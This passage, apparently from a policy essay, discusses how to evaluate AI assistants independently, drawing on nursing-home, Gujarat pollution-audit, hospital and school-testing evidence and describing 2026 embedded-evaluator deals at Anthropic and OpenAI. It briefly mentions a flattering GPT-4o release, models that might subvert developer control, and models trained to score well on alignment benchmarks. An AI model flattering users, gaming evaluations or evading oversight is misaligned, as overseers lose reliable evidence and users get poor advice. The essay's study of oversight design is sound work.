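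The evaluator should also check whether the held-out measure can detect an improvement. One way is to have experts rewrite 200 replies, then score both versions on that measure. If the experts' versions score no higher, a flat result is weak evidence about the assistant. The evaluator can also compare the latest gains with those of past versions. If a 10-point gain on the rewarded score has usually come with a 5-point gain on the held-out one, a 1-point gain this time is a warning, provided the measurement error is small enough to tell 1 from 5. Before Meta released version 12 of its chat model, two measures that had usually moved together pointed in opposite directions, and the result of the live experiment matched the less favorable one.

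### Decide in advance which disagreements stop a release

These checks take days or weeks, and a developer with a finished product will be tempted to believe whichever signal is favourable, as OpenAI did when it released its flattering GPT-4o update. The evaluator should therefore write down beforehand how large a disagreement must be to delay a release, who will run the check and how long it may take.

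The rule can depend on what is at stake. If users like a new version's tone but inspectors find it too chatty, the developer can release it and investigate afterwards. If inspectors find that more of the new version's replies encourage people to stop taking their medicines, the developer should keep the old version until someone has explained the disagreement, however much users like the new one.

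## Deciding who measures and what depends on the result

The effect of a rule for delaying a release depends on who applies it. By default, the developer does. The developer also holds the conversations, pays for the tests, chooses who runs them, edits what the testers publish and loses money if the release is delayed. American nursing homes and Indian factories have worked under similar arrangements. Regulators changed some of these arrangements, and researchers measured the effects.

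### Who collects the data

Until 2018, a nursing home's staffing rating was based on a form the home filled in at its inspection, covering the previous two weeks. A home could inflate its rating by reporting hours nobody had worked, or by bringing in extra staff when it expected inspectors.

In 2010, Congress told CMS to collect staffing data from payroll and other records that auditors could check. Homes began submitting these records in July 2016, and CMS started using them in the star ratings in April 2018. Every quarter, each home now reports the hours it paid each staff member for each day. Adding staff for a fortnight hardly changes a quarterly average, and if CMS asks to see a home's pay records, any invented hours have to match them.

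Daily records also showed what the old form could not, such as low weekend staffing and days without a registered nurse. CMS has since added both to the rating.

Some problems remained. The nursing home still compiles and submits the file itself, so although an auditor can check it, it is not independent in the way a hospital's bill is. The file records paid hours but not what staff did during them, and its registered nurse total includes nurses with administrative duties. Homes also kept adding staff during inspections.

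An assistant's server log records each conversation as it happens, but the developer keeps the log, so evaluators who sample from it also need to check that it is complete. They can recruit users to save copies of their own conversations, then look for those conversations in the log. If 2% of conversations are missing at random, there is a 95% chance that 150 saved conversations will include at least one that the log lacks (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). The check fails if the developer can tell who the recruits are.

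### Who pays and picks the inspector

The best evidence on this choice comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. The state required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to change these rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

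For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat ones.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that hadn't hired them. These firms evidently knew how to take an accurate reading, so the false reports came mostly from the terms of the work.

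The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, with most of the drop at the worst polluters. A separate survey team measured both groups at the end, so the drop doesn't come from a change in how auditors reported pollution. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The trial tested random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody knows how much each contributed, and a regulator that adopted only one might not get the same result. The checks would also be weaker for personal advice, because two inspectors can read the same conversation about a quarrel and honestly disagree, whereas two very different measurements of the same chimney probably mean that one is wrong. Repeat grading would still reveal an inspector who consistently gave higher marks than everyone else.

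Under a similar scheme for assistants, developers would pay into a fund according to their number of users. An outside body would assign inspectors at random from a qualified list and have a second team regrade some transcripts. The list would be short because few people have the skills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, that reviewers need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

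### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading developers let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment, desks, and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, although those examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers and METR is there by invitation.

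In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. The table compares the three arrangements whose published terms are most detailed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
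|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many test and training transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Material in predefined categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
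| Limits on publishing | No company veto | What employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than those its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also spoke of employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's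 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Inspectors learn where to look by talking to staff, which is why nursing home inspectors interview both residents and staff. A home that approved each interviewee in advance would get a more favorable report.

These arrangements go about halfway toward the Gujarat reforms. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and Transluce accepts none from OpenAI apart from computing, equipment and workspace. But the companies still pick their assessors instead of having them assigned at random, and no second team repeats the assessors' work. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, which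 OpenAI can grant or refuse. Even without a fee, an assessor that writes a harsh report risks not being invited back.

Of the four assessors, Goodfire is the least like an inspector. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the role looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the programme overall and thinks the assessors are well chosen.

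None of the announced work examines how assistants treat their users day to day. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo is looking for models that try to subvert their developers' control, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR's first report at Anthropic covered how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Transluce comes closest, because it will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation, but the transcripts it will read come from training and evaluation, not from users asking about their medication.

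This is a choice of priorities. A team with access to training data and monitoring systems could also randomly sample live conversations, subject to users' privacy, and nothing in the arrangements prevents a developer from inviting someone to do it.

The law is moving in the same direction as these pilots. From 2028, Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Like similar laws in California and New York, the Illinois law targets severe risks from the most capable models, so a developer could probably pass its audit while its assistant flattered people about their quarrels. Audits were already compulsory in Gujarat when auditors there were reporting 7% instead of 59%. How much the Illinois audits reveal will depend on who picks the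 auditors and whether anybody checks their work. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### Who may edit the report

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an assessor can publicly disagree with the company hosting it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

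METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The assessment began in August, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which is broader than the terms Anthropic announced in October. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact under the October terms, and reports that METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

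Redactions on this scale can be avoided. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The later assessment concerned how quickly a company improves its models, which competitors would like to know.

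A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, refused, explaining that the missing material could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a reason for not publishing something does not justify refusing to show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

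An evaluator can apply Byrne's distinction by agreeing before starting that the company may remove trade secrets from the public version but that a named outside body receives the full version. Transluce has part of this arrangement, since its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI describes that committee as independent, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment, so a regulator would be a stronger choice.

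In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that private verification is enough at this stage. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing them because there are settled rules for what the books should contain. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A reader who sees only the verdict therefore has to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as their honesty.

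Cotra is writing about loss of control, but standards for good personal advice are hardly more settled, so readers need to see the evidence for verdicts on advice too. There is less reason to hide this evidence. Knowing, for example, that an assistant fails to ask about falls in 30% of conversations about dizziness would not help a competitor build a faster model. The sensitive material is what users wrote, and an evaluator can protect that while publishing the criteria, the sampling method, the number of conversations and the failure rates. The contract should bar the company from redacting any of these four things.

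It should also require the evaluator to announce each assessment before it starts. A company without a veto can still benefit from selective publication if it commissions several assessments and the ones that go badly quietly end early.

### Whether anything should depend on the score

Some argue that measurement without consequences is wasted effort, because busy managers attend to the problems that lose them money or customers. Others reply that consequences encourage gaming as well as improvement, and that a provider afraid of punishment will stop looking for its own mistakes. They would keep at least some measures for learning only, with no penalty, bonus or ranking attached.

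Some of the best evidence for attaching consequences to a measure comes from English hospitals. In the early 2000s, the government set maximum waiting times, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs. Scotland had no comparable regime. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) found that the targets reduced waiting in England without drawing effort away from less closely watched care or leaving patients in worse health when they went home. The multitask model gives reason to fear the opposite. Some hospitals did game their figures, and in 2001 government auditors named nine trusts that had adjusted their waiting lists improperly. But patients know how long they have waited, which limits how far a hospital can falsify the figures.

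The nursing home evidence gives weaker support for the same point, since citations seemed to work better where they brought larger fines. In Gujarat, the regulator received the honest audits and could act on them. In a second experiment there, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues increased only inspections. The regulator visited a random group of plants more often, and those plants complied only slightly better. A plant can tolerate many visits if it has little reason to expect a penalty. The researchers estimated that visits inspectors chose themselves, often to plants they suspected of extreme pollution, achieved three times as much as the same number of random visits.

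Much of the evidence on the other side comes from schools. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for suspicious patterns of answers and sudden jumps in marks in Chicago's elementary schools. It estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year, and found that cheating increased when the stakes were higher. In Texas, schools' reputations and rewards depended on a state test. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that gains on that test were often several times larger than gains on a national test.

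That comparison was possible only because the national test was a held-out measure with no stakes for the schools. It is given to a sample of pupils and produces no score for an individual school, so teachers had nothing to gain by preparing their classes for it.

The less often anyone checks, the larger the penalty has to be. Cheating becomes unprofitable when the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. In California, five-star nursing homes earned $6.44 more per resident per day than three-star homes. If the stars caused that whole difference, which is doubtful, two extra stars would be worth about $235,000 a year to a home with 100 residents. The fine would have to exceed $4.7 million if the chance of being caught were 1 in 20, but only $470,000 if it were 1 in 2. Regulators are rarely willing or legally able to impose the larger fine, so frequent checks are the more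 realistic deterrent.

The calculation applies only if somebody weighs the odds. A penalty can influence an assistant's behavior only through the people who decide what to train it on, how hard to look for failures and when to release it.

Those people can also respond to a penalty by looking less hard for problems. American aviation deals with this by separating reports from punishment. Pilots who break a rule by accident can report it to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the regulator generally waives its penalty if they do so within ten days. The reports show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often, because pilots choose whether to send them. Nobody has run a trial to find out how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

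Attaching consequences to a measure led to real improvements when outsiders could check the measure and it covered something that mattered in itself, such as waiting times or pollution. When providers reported on themselves, or when a test covered only a narrow sample of what pupils should learn, consequences mostly just improved the numbers. The evidence therefore doesn't fit either side's general claim.

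For an assistant that people consult about health, money and relationships, consequences are best based on the rate of severe failures that independent inspectors find in a random sample of live conversations. If the rate is too high, the developer could lose a contract or have to withdraw a version. The developer should face no penalty for failures it finds and reports itself, but a heavy penalty for failures it finds and conceals.

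The evaluator should keep at least one further measure for learning only. This is hard once the results are public, because a hospital choosing an assistant may write the score into its contract, and the developer's staff will start to watch it. The national school test avoided this by publishing no figure that anyone could use to reward or punish a school. An evaluator could similarly publish the average across all assistants and give each developer's result only to the regulator.
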